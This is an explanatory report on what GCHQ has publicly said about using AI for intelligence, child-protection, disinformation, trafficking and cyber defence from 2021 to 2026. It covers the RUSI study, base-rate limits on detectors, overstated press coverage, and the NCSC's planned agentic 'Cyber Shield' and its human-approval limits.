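# What GCHQ Has Said About Using AI in Intelligence and Cyber Defence

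## GCHQ and its position on AI before 2021

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the British agency that gathers intelligence from communications and protects national systems from cyber attack. It is a little over a century old, and its predecessors include the Bletchley Park codebreakers of the Second World War. It works mainly from Cheltenham, London and Manchester. GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, published in February 2021 (hereafter "the 2021 paper"), names four areas where artificial intelligence (AI) could help the agency, though its role differs between them: online child sexual abuse, foreign state disinformation, cyber attacks, and trafficking in people, drugs and weapons.

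### What GCHQ does

GCHQ divides its work into five mission areas in the 2021 paper:

- Counter-terrorism, alongside the police, the armed forces, the domestic security service MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6. This includes suppressing recruitment propaganda online.
- Cyber security.
- "Strategic advantage", which mostly means managing threats from hostile states. GCHQ's examples include its response to North Korea's WannaCry cyber attack and to Russia's use of a nerve agent in Salisbury.
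- Countering serious crime, including child sexual abuse, cyber crime and people trafficking.
- Support to military operations.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that leads on cyber security, and it operates much more publicly than the rest of the agency. The government created it in 2016 by merging several older bodies. The NCSC's *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online* lists these as GCHQ's information assurance arm (CESG), the national computer emergency team CERT-UK, the Centre for Cyber Assessment, and the cyber staff of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. The NCSC advises companies and the public, and helps to contain the damage and restore services after serious attacks. Its statements about AI are therefore GCHQ statements, but they come from the agency's defensive side.

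GCHQ carries out cyber defence and gathers foreign intelligence itself, but it supports other agencies in fighting serious crime. The National Crime Agency (NCA) leads the fight against organised crime and coordinates the police response to online child sexual abuse, according to the National Cyber Force, which runs Britain's offensive cyber operations and also has a supporting role in this work. In the 2021 paper, GCHQ described its role against trafficking as being "to support" the NCA and the police, and wrote of helping its law enforcement partners to discover and disrupt crime.

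GCHQ and the National Crime Agency (NCA) set up a Joint Operations Cell in Warrington, where their officers sit together. According to Computer Weekly's *GCHQ and NCA join forces to police dark web*, its first target was online child sexual exploitation. Law enforcement makes the arrests, so if GCHQ builds software that picks out grooming in chat messages, a police investigator may well be the one who acts on the result.

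### The law and the overseers

The division of labour has a legal basis in the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which gives GCHQ two functions. It may monitor, make use of or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions, and obtain information from them and from encrypted material. It also advises government and, where it sees fit, the general public on languages, cryptography and the protection of information. GCHQ may exercise the first function only in the interests of national security, in the interests of the country's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or "in support of the prevention or detection of serious crime".

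The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs intrusive methods such as interception, hacking into equipment, and acquiring large datasets. A Secretary of State must authorise an interception warrant, and an independent Judicial Commissioner must then approve it. GCHQ calls the Act "technology neutral". On that reading, the agency needs no separate legal permission to use AI, and the software is subject to the tests that already apply to the data.

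Those tests are necessity and proportionality. Under GCHQ's working definition, an activity is necessary if it meets a valid intelligence requirement under one of the purposes in the 1994 Act and there is no reasonable prospect of getting the information another way. To judge proportionality, GCHQ weighs case by case how intrusive the plan is against how much it would yield, and interference must be kept to the minimum needed. GCHQ wrote in 2021 that, for AI, it makes this assessment when it considers using operational data to train and test software and again when it applies the software to operational data.

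Several bodies check the agency's work:

- The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects how agencies use their surveillance powers, and can audit the necessity and proportionality assessments just described. Its Judicial Commissioners approve warrants.
- IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a small group of scientists and engineers, advises the commissioners on changing technology and on ways to limit intrusion. It is purely advisory: IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* states that its advice cannot constrain a commissioner's decision. The computing scientist Muffy Calder chairs it, and IPCO (2026) announced her reappointment for two more years.
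- The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament has nine members from both Houses, who routinely see highly classified material. It oversees GCHQ's policies, spending, administration and operations, but it has no right to demand information about current operations and needs ministers' agreement to examine them. It also works behind closed doors and relies on the government to supply information, as the Institute for Government points out.
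- The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is a judicial body that hears complaints, free of charge, from anyone who believes a public authority has used covert techniques against them unlawfully.

### Machine learning in GCHQ's own examples

GCHQ describes AI as software that can learn to find complex patterns in data, and it mostly means machine learning. In machine learning, developers supply example data, called training data, and the software searches for a procedure that does well on those examples, whereas in ordinary software a person writes the rules. The resulting procedure is the model. GCHQ's simplified description is that the software cycles through a huge number of possible algorithms, though in practice it usually adjusts numbers inside one algorithm. The training data shapes the model, so gaps or prejudices in the data carry over into it.

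GCHQ illustrates supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, with a case from medicine. A specialist wants to know which patients in a large group most urgently need treatment for eye disease. Experts tag each scan in a collection of anonymised retina scans with the correct diagnosis. The software predicts which scans show disease, compares its predictions with the tags, and repeats the process until it stops improving. The developer then tests the model on new tagged scans, because a model can do well on its training examples without learning anything that applies to other scans. If it passes, doctors can use it to decide whom to see first, but they still make the diagnosis.

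Unsupervised learning uses untagged data. GCHQ's example is a security analyst looking for malicious software on a network whose past activity has not been labelled as good or bad. The analyst's software builds a model of normal activity and flags departures from it, such as a strange surge in traffic, for an expert to examine.

Supervised learning needs many past cases that someone has already judged, and it performs poorly on cases unlike them. Unsupervised learning can catch new kinds of attack, but it flags any unusual activity, including harmless activity such as an engineer running a large backup at three in the morning. Models also become outdated, and GCHQ remarks that a system that was good at spotting malware several years ago is unlikely to be as good today unless someone updates it.

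### The 2020 RUSI study

The year before its own paper, GCHQ commissioned *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020) from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. The study drew mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people across the national security community. The researchers also consulted police, companies, academics, lawyers and civil society groups, and reviewed the published literature. The BBC's *UK spies will need artificial intelligence* described their access as unprecedented.

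Because of that access, the researchers could not always give a source for a finding, and they omitted or sanitised some content in consultation with their project partners, though they state that this did not influence their conclusions. They also wrote mostly about what agencies *could* do. The study is good evidence of what informed insiders thought AI was useful for in early 2020, but rather poor evidence of what GCHQ was running.

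Babuta and colleagues identified three kinds of use. They thought the most immediate gains would come from administration, which covered personnel, finance, logistics, and checks on whether staff were using databases lawfully. The second use was cyber security. Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known threats, whereas a machine learning system can recognise suspicious features in software that nobody has listed yet, or learn a network's normal traffic and respond to anomalies in real time. They noted that attacks now require a faster response than human decision-making allows.

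The remaining use, intelligence analysis, took up most of their attention and includes tasks that vary widely in difficulty. In some, AI takes over tedious looking and listening: transcribing intercepted speech, translating it, identifying a speaker, summarising hours of video, or screening out violent and abusive images so analysts need not see them. In others, it helps sift bulk data, which is data about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no intelligence interest. Bulk interception already narrowed the data in stages. GCHQ chose which communications links to tap, automatically discarded the traffic least likely to matter, and ran queries on the rest. Analysts then picked the results worth reading. AI could make this sifting more accurate and find connections between datasets.

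The researchers were sceptical about the hardest task, behavioural analytics, which uses data about individuals to forecast what they will do. Terrorist violence is rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and the attackers vary widely in background, behaviour and motive, with no consistent profile. Babuta and colleagues also cited a project that used machine learning to predict the course of people's lives from a rich dataset. Its best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. A statistical model may also leave out a detail that did not matter in the historical data but is decisive in a particular case.

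Plotters are also so rare that even a very accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning an attack, and that a system correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. No real system is known to come close to that accuracy, yet this one would flag about 100,000 innocent people along with 99 plotters.

David Anderson, a former Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, held a respectable contrary view. He had examined how MI5 and the police responded to the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, and in a 2019 review that the RUSI researchers quote, he concluded that behavioural analytics was "here to stay" and might identify suspects previously unknown to the authorities. But some of the indicators he had in mind were concrete steps, such as trying to obtain firearms, and he thought the vaguer ones might be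 useful for people already under suspicion. This narrows the disagreement, because neither use is quite the same as scoring a whole population for dangerousness.

Some of the researchers' scepticism may be out of date. Their example of recent progress in language software was OpenAI's GPT-2, a model from 2019, and their expectations about transcription and translation now look modest. Their doubts about predicting terrorism have held up better, because they rest largely on the scarcity and variety of past cases, which a more capable model does not change.

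Babuta and colleagues recommended "augmented intelligence" instead of prediction. The software gathers relevant material from several sources and flags what seems significant, and a human analyst reviews it and makes the judgement. They argued that this keeps most of the benefit, which is getting through an overload of data quickly, and leaves a person to weigh context and answer for the decision. GCHQ adopted the term in the 2021 paper and said it expected to follow this model when using AI to draw conclusions about individuals.

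The researchers warned that even with an analyst in the process, people may defer to the software, making the decision effectively automated. They wanted systems to show margins of error in a form that non-specialists could understand, so that an analyst would have some grounds for disagreeing with the software.

Babuta and colleagues did not take a side on whether AI makes surveillance more or less intrusive. One argument is that AI reduces intrusion because people read fewer private messages. Another is that collecting and processing the data is itself the intrusion, and that AI makes it worse by allowing agencies to process material they previously lacked the staff to examine. Babuta and colleagues noted that European case law gives little support to the idea that machine analysis is inherently less intrusive. They also found that existing authorisation processes concentrated on the collection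 of data, although new software can extract far more from a dataset that an agency already has. They therefore wanted agencies to reassess necessity and proportionality whenever they apply AI to data they already hold.

### Possible, planned and current use

Public statements about GCHQ and AI describe three kinds of use, which press reports have often failed to distinguish. A use is *possible* if GCHQ says AI could do something, *planned* if GCHQ says it intends to use AI for that purpose, and *current* if GCHQ says it already does.

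Grading the statements in the 2021 paper takes some care because of their wording. When GCHQ writes that AI "could be deployed" to help check facts, it is clearly describing a possible use. Statements with "will" are harder to grade. GCHQ says that AI "will be a vital tool" for the NCSC, which sounds like a plan, but it introduces the list that follows as examples of how AI "could" help. The general ambition therefore counts as planned, and each item on the list counts as possible unless GCHQ says something firmer about that item.

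GCHQ said that it assesses necessity and proportionality when applying AI software to operational data. This implies that it was already applying some, but GCHQ did not name a task in that statement. By 2021 it also had an AI Lab building prototypes, and it had been working with the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, on a research roadmap for cyber defence. Both were research activities and do not count as operational uses of AI.

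## The four uses named in the 2021 paper

In the 2021 paper, GCHQ gives two pages to each of the four areas, with some facts about the threat and a list of ways AI might help. It introduces the lists for child sexual abuse and trafficking with "some examples of how AI could assist us". On disinformation, it writes that AI "could also assist the UK". GCHQ also introduces the cyber list with "could", though some items are firmer, such as its prediction that what it learns "will help us to spot malicious software faster". All the items are possible uses, since none describes software that GCHQ was already running.

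The statistics on these pages measure the threats and are not evidence of how well AI works. GCHQ cites estimates that 300,000 people in the UK present a sexual threat to children and that 4,772 organised crime groups involve more than 350,000 people. Almost half of British businesses had reported a security breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The figure of more than 500 arrests a month for child sexual abuse covers police work in general, and GCHQ does not credit any of those arrests to AI.

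GCHQ describes each technique in only a sentence or so and rarely names a method. Most of these tasks have standard methods, which give a fair idea of what the software would need, even if GCHQ's own tools work differently.

### Online child sexual abuse

GCHQ's first suggestion is software that checks messages and chat rooms for possible grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. The usual approach is supervised learning on conversations that experts have labelled as grooming or harmless. Some systems classify a whole conversation at once, which may be too late for the child. The system in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) checks the messages in order, then stops and raises an alert at the first one it classifies as risky. If it finds none, it classifies the conversation as normal.

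Good training examples are scarce. The dataset in that study held 11,802 normal conversations and only 69 grooming conversations with message-by-message labels. Most detectors have also been trained on chats with decoys, adults posing as children. Bihani (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, notes that researchers dispute whether these chats resemble real grooming. Bihani also found that classifiers made more mistakes on high-risk conversations, because groomers use indirect and coded language to manipulate children. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a research review, adds that models are better at identifying offenders than at recognising vulnerable victims, and calls for work in more languages.

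GCHQ also suggested that AI could highlight the exchange of illegal images. Levy and Robinson (2022) explain in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* how commercial platforms do this. Levy was technical director at the NCSC and Robinson at GCHQ, but they were not describing GCHQ's systems or government policy. To find known images, a platform computes a fingerprint of each picture, called a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes or otherwise alters the picture. It then compares the fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Levy and Robinson cite private tests of one such tool, PhotoDNA, which caught more than 99% of known images after standard alterations and wrongly matched about 1 innocent picture in 50 billion.

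New images have no fingerprint on file, so platforms use a classifier trained to detect features such as nudity and apparent age. Classifiers make many more mistakes than fingerprint matching does. On most platforms, a human moderator therefore checks what the software flags, a child protection organisation checks it again, and the police then decide whether to act.

To track an offender's disguised identities across several accounts, software can compare writing style, hours of activity, reused photographs, shared contacts and technical traces, and then score how likely it is that one person runs two accounts. It would need data from more than one service because, as Levy and Robinson describe, groomers keep up personas on several platforms and move victims to those they think are less closely monitored. An analyst would have to check each link, since a wrong one could implicate a stranger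 in a crime.

The dark web consists of sites reachable only through special software, such as Tor, which hides where the sites are hosted. Software can follow links between hidden sites, sort the pages by content and give investigators a list of services to examine. GCHQ added that AI could help law enforcement infiltrate rings of offenders, but did not say how.

Another group of suggestions concerns images and messages that the authorities have already seized or intercepted. Cavan and Killworth (2019), two senior GCHQ officials writing for the online forum about:intel, had already said in *GCHQ embraces AI, but not as a black box* that sorting seized media suits AI because the task is narrow and well defined. Software could match known pictures by their fingerprints, score the rest and put the most likely ones at the top of an investigator's queue. It could also look for the same face or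 room in different pictures, or follow chains of contact, to help identify victims and accomplices. Cavan and Killworth wanted GCHQ to be able to explain the mathematics and data behind such a ranking, and to justify the result. The main worry is that nobody may ever open the files at the bottom of the queue.

The same sorting could spare analysts from seeing traumatic material. GCHQ suggested running AI over both the content of communications and their metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. If the software recognises 400 files as copies of a known video, analysts don't need to watch each one. People would still have to look at new material, and metadata alone is a weak substitute for viewing it. Levy and Robinson gave the example of a new account that contacts many apparent children and gets many rejections, which might belong to a groomer or to a spammer. They doubted that a judge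 would authorise an intrusive investigation on the strength of a score based on such metadata.

### Why false alarms matter

Grooming detectors face the same difficulty as attempts to predict terrorism because both look for something very rare. In a hypothetical example, a detector scans 10 million conversations, 100 of which involve grooming, and catches 95 of the 100. Its usefulness then depends on how many of the other 9,999,900 it wrongly flags.

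| Invented false-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |

If each alert took an analyst five minutes to check, the first detector would create more than 8,000 hours of work, or about five years for one person, and the second would create about 90 hours. Without checking, even the better detector would leave about 1,000 innocent conversations under suspicion of a serious crime. Checking also intrudes on privacy, because someone has to read the conversations.

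Both detectors catch 95% of grooming conversations, so that figure is of little use without the false-alarm rate. GCHQ gave neither rate in the 2021 paper, and it didn't say how widely it would scan, which matters just as much. If investigators ran the worse detector on only 10,000 conversations from seized devices, including the same 100 grooming conversations, it would raise 95 true alerts and about 99 false ones, so about half of its alerts would be right.

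Research results can mislead for the same reason. About 1 in 170 conversations in the dataset described above involved grooming, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the invented example, so a detector's alerts would be right far more often on that dataset.

Levy and Robinson make a similar argument with real figures. They examined a published Facebook system that uses metadata to find spammers, scammers, and fake or hacked accounts. When Facebook tuned it so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, the system found only half of the abusive accounts. About 5% of all accounts were abusive, and Levy and Robinson expected child abusers' accounts to be orders of magnitude rarer. Matching known images largely avoids this problem. At PhotoDNA's reported error rate, 10 million innocent pictures would most likely produce no false matches.

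### Foreign state disinformation

GCHQ wrote that hostile states can use AI to produce false content, including deepfakes (fabricated video or audio recordings). They can also use chatbots to bring fake personas into debates and aim tailored political messages at individual users.

GCHQ's first proposed defence is "machine-assisted fact checking" against trusted sources. Typically, software picks out a factual claim, searches trusted documents for relevant passages, and estimates whether they support or contradict it. A person then reads the passages and decides. This works best on claims that somebody has already investigated. It is less useful against new rumours or true statements arranged to mislead. People may also disagree about which sources to trust.

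A deepfake detector learns from real and fabricated recordings to spot the traces that fabrication leaves. Those traces change as deepfake tools improve, so the detector needs regular retraining on new examples. If it flags a recording as fake, an analyst would still need other evidence to establish who made it, since not all fakes come from foreign states.

GCHQ next suggested using AI to detect and block botnets. Strictly, a botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls without their owners' knowledge, but GCHQ was concerned with botnets that run machine-generated social media accounts. Software can look for accounts that were created at about the same time, post the same text or follow one another. The Facebook system works on this general principle. It uses tens of thousands of measurements of each account's behaviour and connections, and learns first from a large set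 of accounts that software has labelled roughly, then from a smaller set that people have labelled carefully.

Such accounts should be easier to find than groomers, because they need to reach many people, whereas a groomer cultivates a few and tries to look normal. They are still hard to eliminate. Levy and Robinson report that Facebook's system reduced abusive accounts from 5.2% to 3.8% of the total. Genuine campaigners also post identical messages at the same time, so a person would need to check the accounts before anyone blocked them. On a commercial platform, the company that runs it would presumably do the blocking.

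Troll farms are harder to detect because they pay real people to write provocative posts. The evidence is more likely to be shared phone numbers or network addresses, or posting times that match office hours in another country. GCHQ might have an advantage here, since foreign intelligence can in principle reveal who is running a farm. It wanted to find the farms so that someone could mount online operations against their accounts. That is a much more serious step than labelling a post as false, and GCHQ did not say who would take it or how certain the analysts would have to be.

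### Trafficking

GCHQ proposed using AI to map the international networks that traffic people, drugs and weapons. Such a map shows people, accounts and companies as points, with a line between any two that are linked by a call, message or payment. The software first has to work out which records belong to the same person, who may use several phones and names. It can then pick out tightly connected groups and the people who link them. The data would include communications metadata, account details and financial records.

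A line on the map shows contact but does not prove guilt. A landlord or a taxi driver may have links to every member of a gang without knowing what the gang does. Investigators would have to find out what each connection means.

"Following the money" applies the same idea to payments. Traffickers split sums and pass them through many accounts so that no single transfer looks suspicious. Software can search for chains of transfers with revealing start and end points. GCHQ thought this might even expose state sponsors or links to terrorism. It also noted that criminals use bitcoin to conceal transactions. Bitcoin payments are recorded on a public ledger, however, so the main difficulty is finding out who owns the addresses.

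GCHQ's last suggestion is to combine imagery, messages, sensor data and other information to "track and predict the delivery of illegal cargos". For example, a satellite picture might show a ship near a quiet stretch of coast at a time when its location signal was off and a suspect was sending messages about a pickup. Each fact is weak evidence alone, but together they might justify a search. The prediction would draw on earlier smuggling routes, but smugglers change their routes when they start losing cargoes, and GCHQ acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that AI struggles where the past is a poor guide to the future. Officers can check a prediction about a cargo by opening the container, though, and a mistake usually does much less harm than a false accusation against a person.

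### Cyber attacks

GCHQ describes its approach to malicious software in more detail than the other uses. Its "mining" is a continuous search for patterns of complex behaviour on networks and devices, including anomalies such as odd website requests, unusual blocks of data and suspicious emails. The findings go into a "dictionary" of known patterns, which then helps to identify malicious software.

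Suppose an office computer starts contacting an unfamiliar website every ten minutes overnight, sending a small block of scrambled data each time. Mining flags this as unusual. An analyst investigates, finds a similar report from another organisation and concludes that the computer is infected. The pattern then goes into the dictionary, so it triggers a warning as soon as it appears on another network. GCHQ's description includes the comparison with reports from elsewhere, which is probably important because many anomalies are harmless. A mistaken entry could lead defenders to block legitimate activity on every network that uses the dictionary.

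GCHQ also suggested that AI could trace malicious software to its origin, both to identify the attacker and to take down the source. The usual evidence includes reused code, known servers and characteristic habits. Software can compare these with thousands of earlier cases, but attackers borrow each other's code and sometimes plant false clues. Analysts and ministers would also need more than a similarity score before blaming a foreign state, because doing so is a political act.

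The remaining use is finding vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, and repairing them sooner. GCHQ also wanted to help industry make better products. AI can check a program's code for known kinds of mistake or try large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, and an engineer then confirms the flaw and fixes it. GCHQ's director has since said that the latest AI is rapidly exposing flaws in technology that society relies on, according to Newswav's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good*. Attackers can use the same methods, so the benefit depends on how quickly someone repairs the flaws.

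### When software may act without a person

GCHQ distinguished between decisions about people and the defence of computer networks. It thought AI could help sort data and suggest behaviour to watch for, but was "not yet sophisticated enough to be trusted to make independent decisions" about individuals. For decisions about people, GCHQ intended to keep to "augmented intelligence", with an analyst making the judgement.

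Cyber defence is an exception because of its speed. GCHQ remarked that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a human to confirm its decision. The summary at the front of the paper omits this exception and describes GCHQ's AI as supporting decisions "rather than determining" them. The exception matters more now that GCHQ's director has said the agency is developing an AI-powered cyber shield, as CyberScoop reported in *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’ with offensive, defensive ramifications*.

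The distinction is sensible, but some cases fall between the two. Automatically blocking a suspected botnet account is a fast defensive measure, but it is also a decision about an individual if the account belongs to a real person. A firewall that cuts off a hospital's computer by mistake can also harm people, even though nobody was under suspicion. GCHQ did not say how it would treat such cases. It also said "not yet", so it could change its position on individuals as the technology improves.

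### Press coverage in February 2021

Many news reports described GCHQ's possible uses of AI as plans or facts. In the Reuters story *Britain's GCHQ cyber spies embrace the AI revolution*, published on 25 February 2021, the day the paper was released, Faulconbridge wrote that GCHQ said it had "fully embraced" AI to counter disinformation and catch child abusers. He described the paper as confirming GCHQ's "full use of the technology". Further down, the story shifts from current use to plans and possibilities, reporting that GCHQ said it "would now fully embrace" AI and that AI "could be deployed" against organised crime and child abusers.

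Other outlets differed just as much on whether GCHQ was already using AI in these ways. Computing's headline, *GCHQ will use AI to combat child abuse and human trafficking*, presents a plan. Paul's *GCHQ Using AI to Fight child Abuse, Disinformation and Trafficking* describes current use in its headline, but the article begins by reporting that GCHQ wants to embrace AI. Digital Watch's *GCHQ report highlights use of AI to prevent child sexual abuse online* says AI "is aiding" the agency in spotting fake news and mapping trafficking networks, which goes well beyond what GCHQ wrote. Computer Weekly's *How GCHQ proposes to implement and use ethical AI* likewise states that AI "provides GCHQ with the ability" to detect botnets. UKAuthority's *GCHQ points to use of AI in protecting UK* correctly gives examples of how AI "could be used".

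The journalists had some excuse, because GCHQ's director at the time, Jeremy Fleming, claimed at the launch that GCHQ was already using AI in at least two of the four areas. Computer Weekly's *GCHQ sets out rules of the road for AI in cyber* quotes his statement that AI was "already invaluable in many of our missions". He added that it helped analysts to manage vast volumes of data and make better decisions, "from protecting children to improving cyber security". But Fleming named no system and gave no results, so his statement does not show that GCHQ was using any particular technique on the lists.

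## What GCHQ has said since 2021

At the 2021 launch, Fleming said AI was already invaluable but didn't name a system. GCHQ's directors have since said several more times that the agency is using AI, each time in a sentence or two with little detail. Cyber defence is the exception, because the NCSC has published a plan for it.

### Directors' statements, 2021 to 2025

Two months after the launch, Fleming gave an online lecture for Imperial College London about technology and national power. In the *Director's 2021 Vincent Briscoe Lecture*, he mentioned AI as an ethical question and as a field in which Britain innovates, but made no claim about GCHQ's use of it. He named disinformation and child sexual abuse as targets for the National Cyber Force's offensive operations. He also said that GCHQ had scanned more than a million NHS internet addresses for vulnerabilities during the pandemic, but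 he didn't describe this as AI, and ordinary software can do it.

Anne Keast-Butler succeeded Fleming in 2023. In May 2024, she told CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference, that GCHQ was using AI "across all parts of the intelligence and security cycle" (Keast-Butler, 2024, *CYBERUK 2024*). She was describing current use, but her claim is very broad. The intelligence cycle usually means deciding what to find out, collecting data, processing and analysing it, and reporting the results. Either far more ambitious uses or just a translation tool at one stage and a search tool at another would at least partly support her claim.

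Just before that, she had listed "exploring how AI can help enhance our capabilities" among GCHQ's priorities, which sounds more tentative. Perhaps GCHQ was using modest tools throughout the cycle and still testing larger ones. She added that it was using advances in AI to strengthen its defences against cyber attacks, but gave no example. She mentioned child abuse and disinformation as things other people use AI for. GCHQ was responding with cyber operations to remove abuse material, but she did not say that these operations used AI.

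In 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published a study of AI in strategic decision-making. GCHQ had commissioned it with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for ministers and senior officials. The commission shows that both bodies took the subject seriously, but it does not show that either had deployed such AI.

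Keast-Butler was a little more specific in October 2025. Staff at GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 already had access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to The Record's *UK facing 'most contested and complex' threat in decades, warns GCHQ director* (2025). That leaves open whether staff were using the models to draft emails or to summarise intercepted messages. One of her priorities was to raise productivity and free analysts for more valuable work, which fits the RUSI researchers' expectation in 2020 that administration would benefit first.

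She also asked which tasks must always involve a person and where GCHQ could "take humans out of the loop". In 2021 GCHQ had kept analysts in charge of decisions about individuals and made an exception for fast network defence. Keast-Butler was talking about automation in general and did not announce a change, but she evidently thought the boundary was unsettled. She expected attackers to have the advantage at times, because GCHQ's ethical approach would rule out some of their tools.

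### The Bletchley Park lecture of May 2026

Keast-Butler gave GCHQ's first annual lecture at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026. Much of what she said about AI concerned the world outside GCHQ, including automated warfare and how quickly companies release new models. One sentence of the full text describes AI in GCHQ's intelligence work. In *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace*, Keast-Butler (2026) said the agency was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available. The aims were to translate foreign languages, "enhance algorithms" and find hard-to-spot information in large amounts of data "faster than ever before".

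This counts as current use because "embedding" describes work under way and "deeper" implies that some frontier AI was there already. "Faster than ever before" also makes more sense if the searching had already begun, although the three tasks could be aims that GCHQ had not yet achieved.

Translation is the clearest of the three. RUSI researchers listed it in 2020 among the things AI could do for intelligence agencies, so it has gone from a possible use to a current one. Finding needles in haystacks presumably means searching large collections of data for the few items that matter. Keast-Butler did not say what the needles were, and finding a missile engineer's phone number requires very different software from finding an unknown terrorist. She also gave no figure for the gain in speed or for how often the software flags the wrong thing.

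"Enhance algorithms" is the vaguest phrase. It could mean that engineers use AI to write better code, or that GCHQ has put language models inside the software that sifts its intelligence. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that GCHQ is building frontier AI into its algorithms for analysing intelligence data. That may be right, but it is more specific than the lecture.

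### Child abuse, disinformation and trafficking

Keast-Butler mentioned child sex offenders once in the lecture, when she said that the National Cyber Force carries out operations every day to counter hostile states, undermine terrorists and "get after child sex offenders and criminals online". She did not mention AI there, and nothing in the lecture indicates that the grooming detectors GCHQ proposed in the 2021 paper are now in use.

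She mentioned Russian attacks on democratic processes and public trust but did not describe any AI that GCHQ uses against disinformation. She did not mention trafficking in people, drugs or weapons. The closest topic she raised was Russia's attempts to smuggle Western technology, which GCHQ is disrupting, though she did not say how.

No director said in these four speeches and interviews, from April 2021 to May 2026, that GCHQ had deployed AI against child abuse, disinformation or trafficking. Fleming's remark at the 2021 launch about protecting children is still the closest to such a claim. GCHQ may have said so elsewhere, and it may be using AI in these areas without announcing it. Based on the public statements covered here, the specific techniques in those areas remain possible uses.

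### Cyber Shield: the announcements

GCHQ has been much more open about cyber defence. Jarvis (2026) made the first announcement on 22 April 2026, in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*. He said the government would need to build AI defences on a national scale to protect the country's most critical networks. These would find and deal with vulnerabilities autonomously, faster than people could. He pointed to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems during testing.

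Jarvis asked the leading AI companies to develop the system with the government because he did not think the government could protect critical infrastructure with off-the-shelf products. He said the government was "laying the groundwork", so this use of AI was still planned. He did not call the system Cyber Shield. He also announced £90 million for cyber resilience, including help for smaller businesses, but gave no separate budget for the AI defences.

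In her lecture five weeks later, Keast-Butler said that GCHQ had developed "the blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability". The planned capability would use agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. She gave no completion date.

Computer Weekly reported that the system "is planned to be up and running within five years". The article does not attribute this target to anyone, and the target does not appear in the lecture, though a reporter may have heard it in a briefing. When the NCSC published more detail in July, it set no timeline, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC promised only to "test, iterate, scale", so the five-year figure is best treated as one outlet's report.

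### How Cyber Shield is supposed to work

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, and a capability director identified only as "Harry G." set out the July plan in a blog post, according to The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running "national-level" cyber ops*. They proposed pairing "red" AI agents, which probe a system for weaknesses as an attacker would, with "blue" agents, which defend it. The names come from the teams in security exercises.

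SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists the six functions that the NCSC thinks the system needs. The descriptions below also draw on Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) and ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*.

| Function | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Agents that system owners can trust to make significant changes to live systems |
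| Federated agents | Agents in separate organisations that can identify one another, communicate securely and take part in national operations |
| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Automated work to find flaws and fix them or limit the danger |
| Coordinated detection and response | Sharing what agents learn in one organisation so that others can detect and contain the same threat |
| National-level scanning | Automated checks of critical British internet addresses, with the results combined to show the country's overall exposure |
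| National-level mitigation | Rapid countermeasures across the country, such as blocking known malicious domains |

Suppose a water company lets a red agent attack its network. The agent finds a flaw in a remote-access server and works out that an intruder could get from there to the pump controls. The blue agent repairs the server, or disconnects it until an engineer can look at it. It then sends a description of the flaw to agents at other utilities, which check their servers. Meanwhile, national scanning shows how many other organisations are exposed, and if criminals are already exploiting the flaw from a known domain, the national system blocks the domain.

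That example is invented, and parts of it are a long way off. According to The Record, automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some of the functions "will need significant progress in research to unlock". It plans to start with government and critical sectors, and according to ITPro, the AI will find vulnerabilities and threats before it starts fixing anything automatically.

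Sharing threats this way resembles the "dictionary" of suspicious patterns in the 2021 paper. The dictionary was mainly for recognising malicious software, but Cyber Shield's agents would also change the systems they protect, so a bad repair could stop the pumps at the water company.

### What could run without human approval

According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC wants AI agents that can act without necessarily waiting for a person, within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. ITPro adds that system owners would authorise the AI to make "significant real-time changes". People would therefore approve kinds of action in advance, and the agents would decide when to take them. This goes well beyond the firewall, GCHQ's 2021 example of a defence that can't wait for a human.

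How much control this leaves to people depends on how broad the permissions are. The plan's clearest example of automatic action is blocking known malicious domains, which is a fairly narrow permission, though it could still hurt an honest business whose website criminals have taken over. Permission to reconfigure a hospital's network would be far broader. The press reports on the plan do not mention any list of actions that would always need a person's approval.

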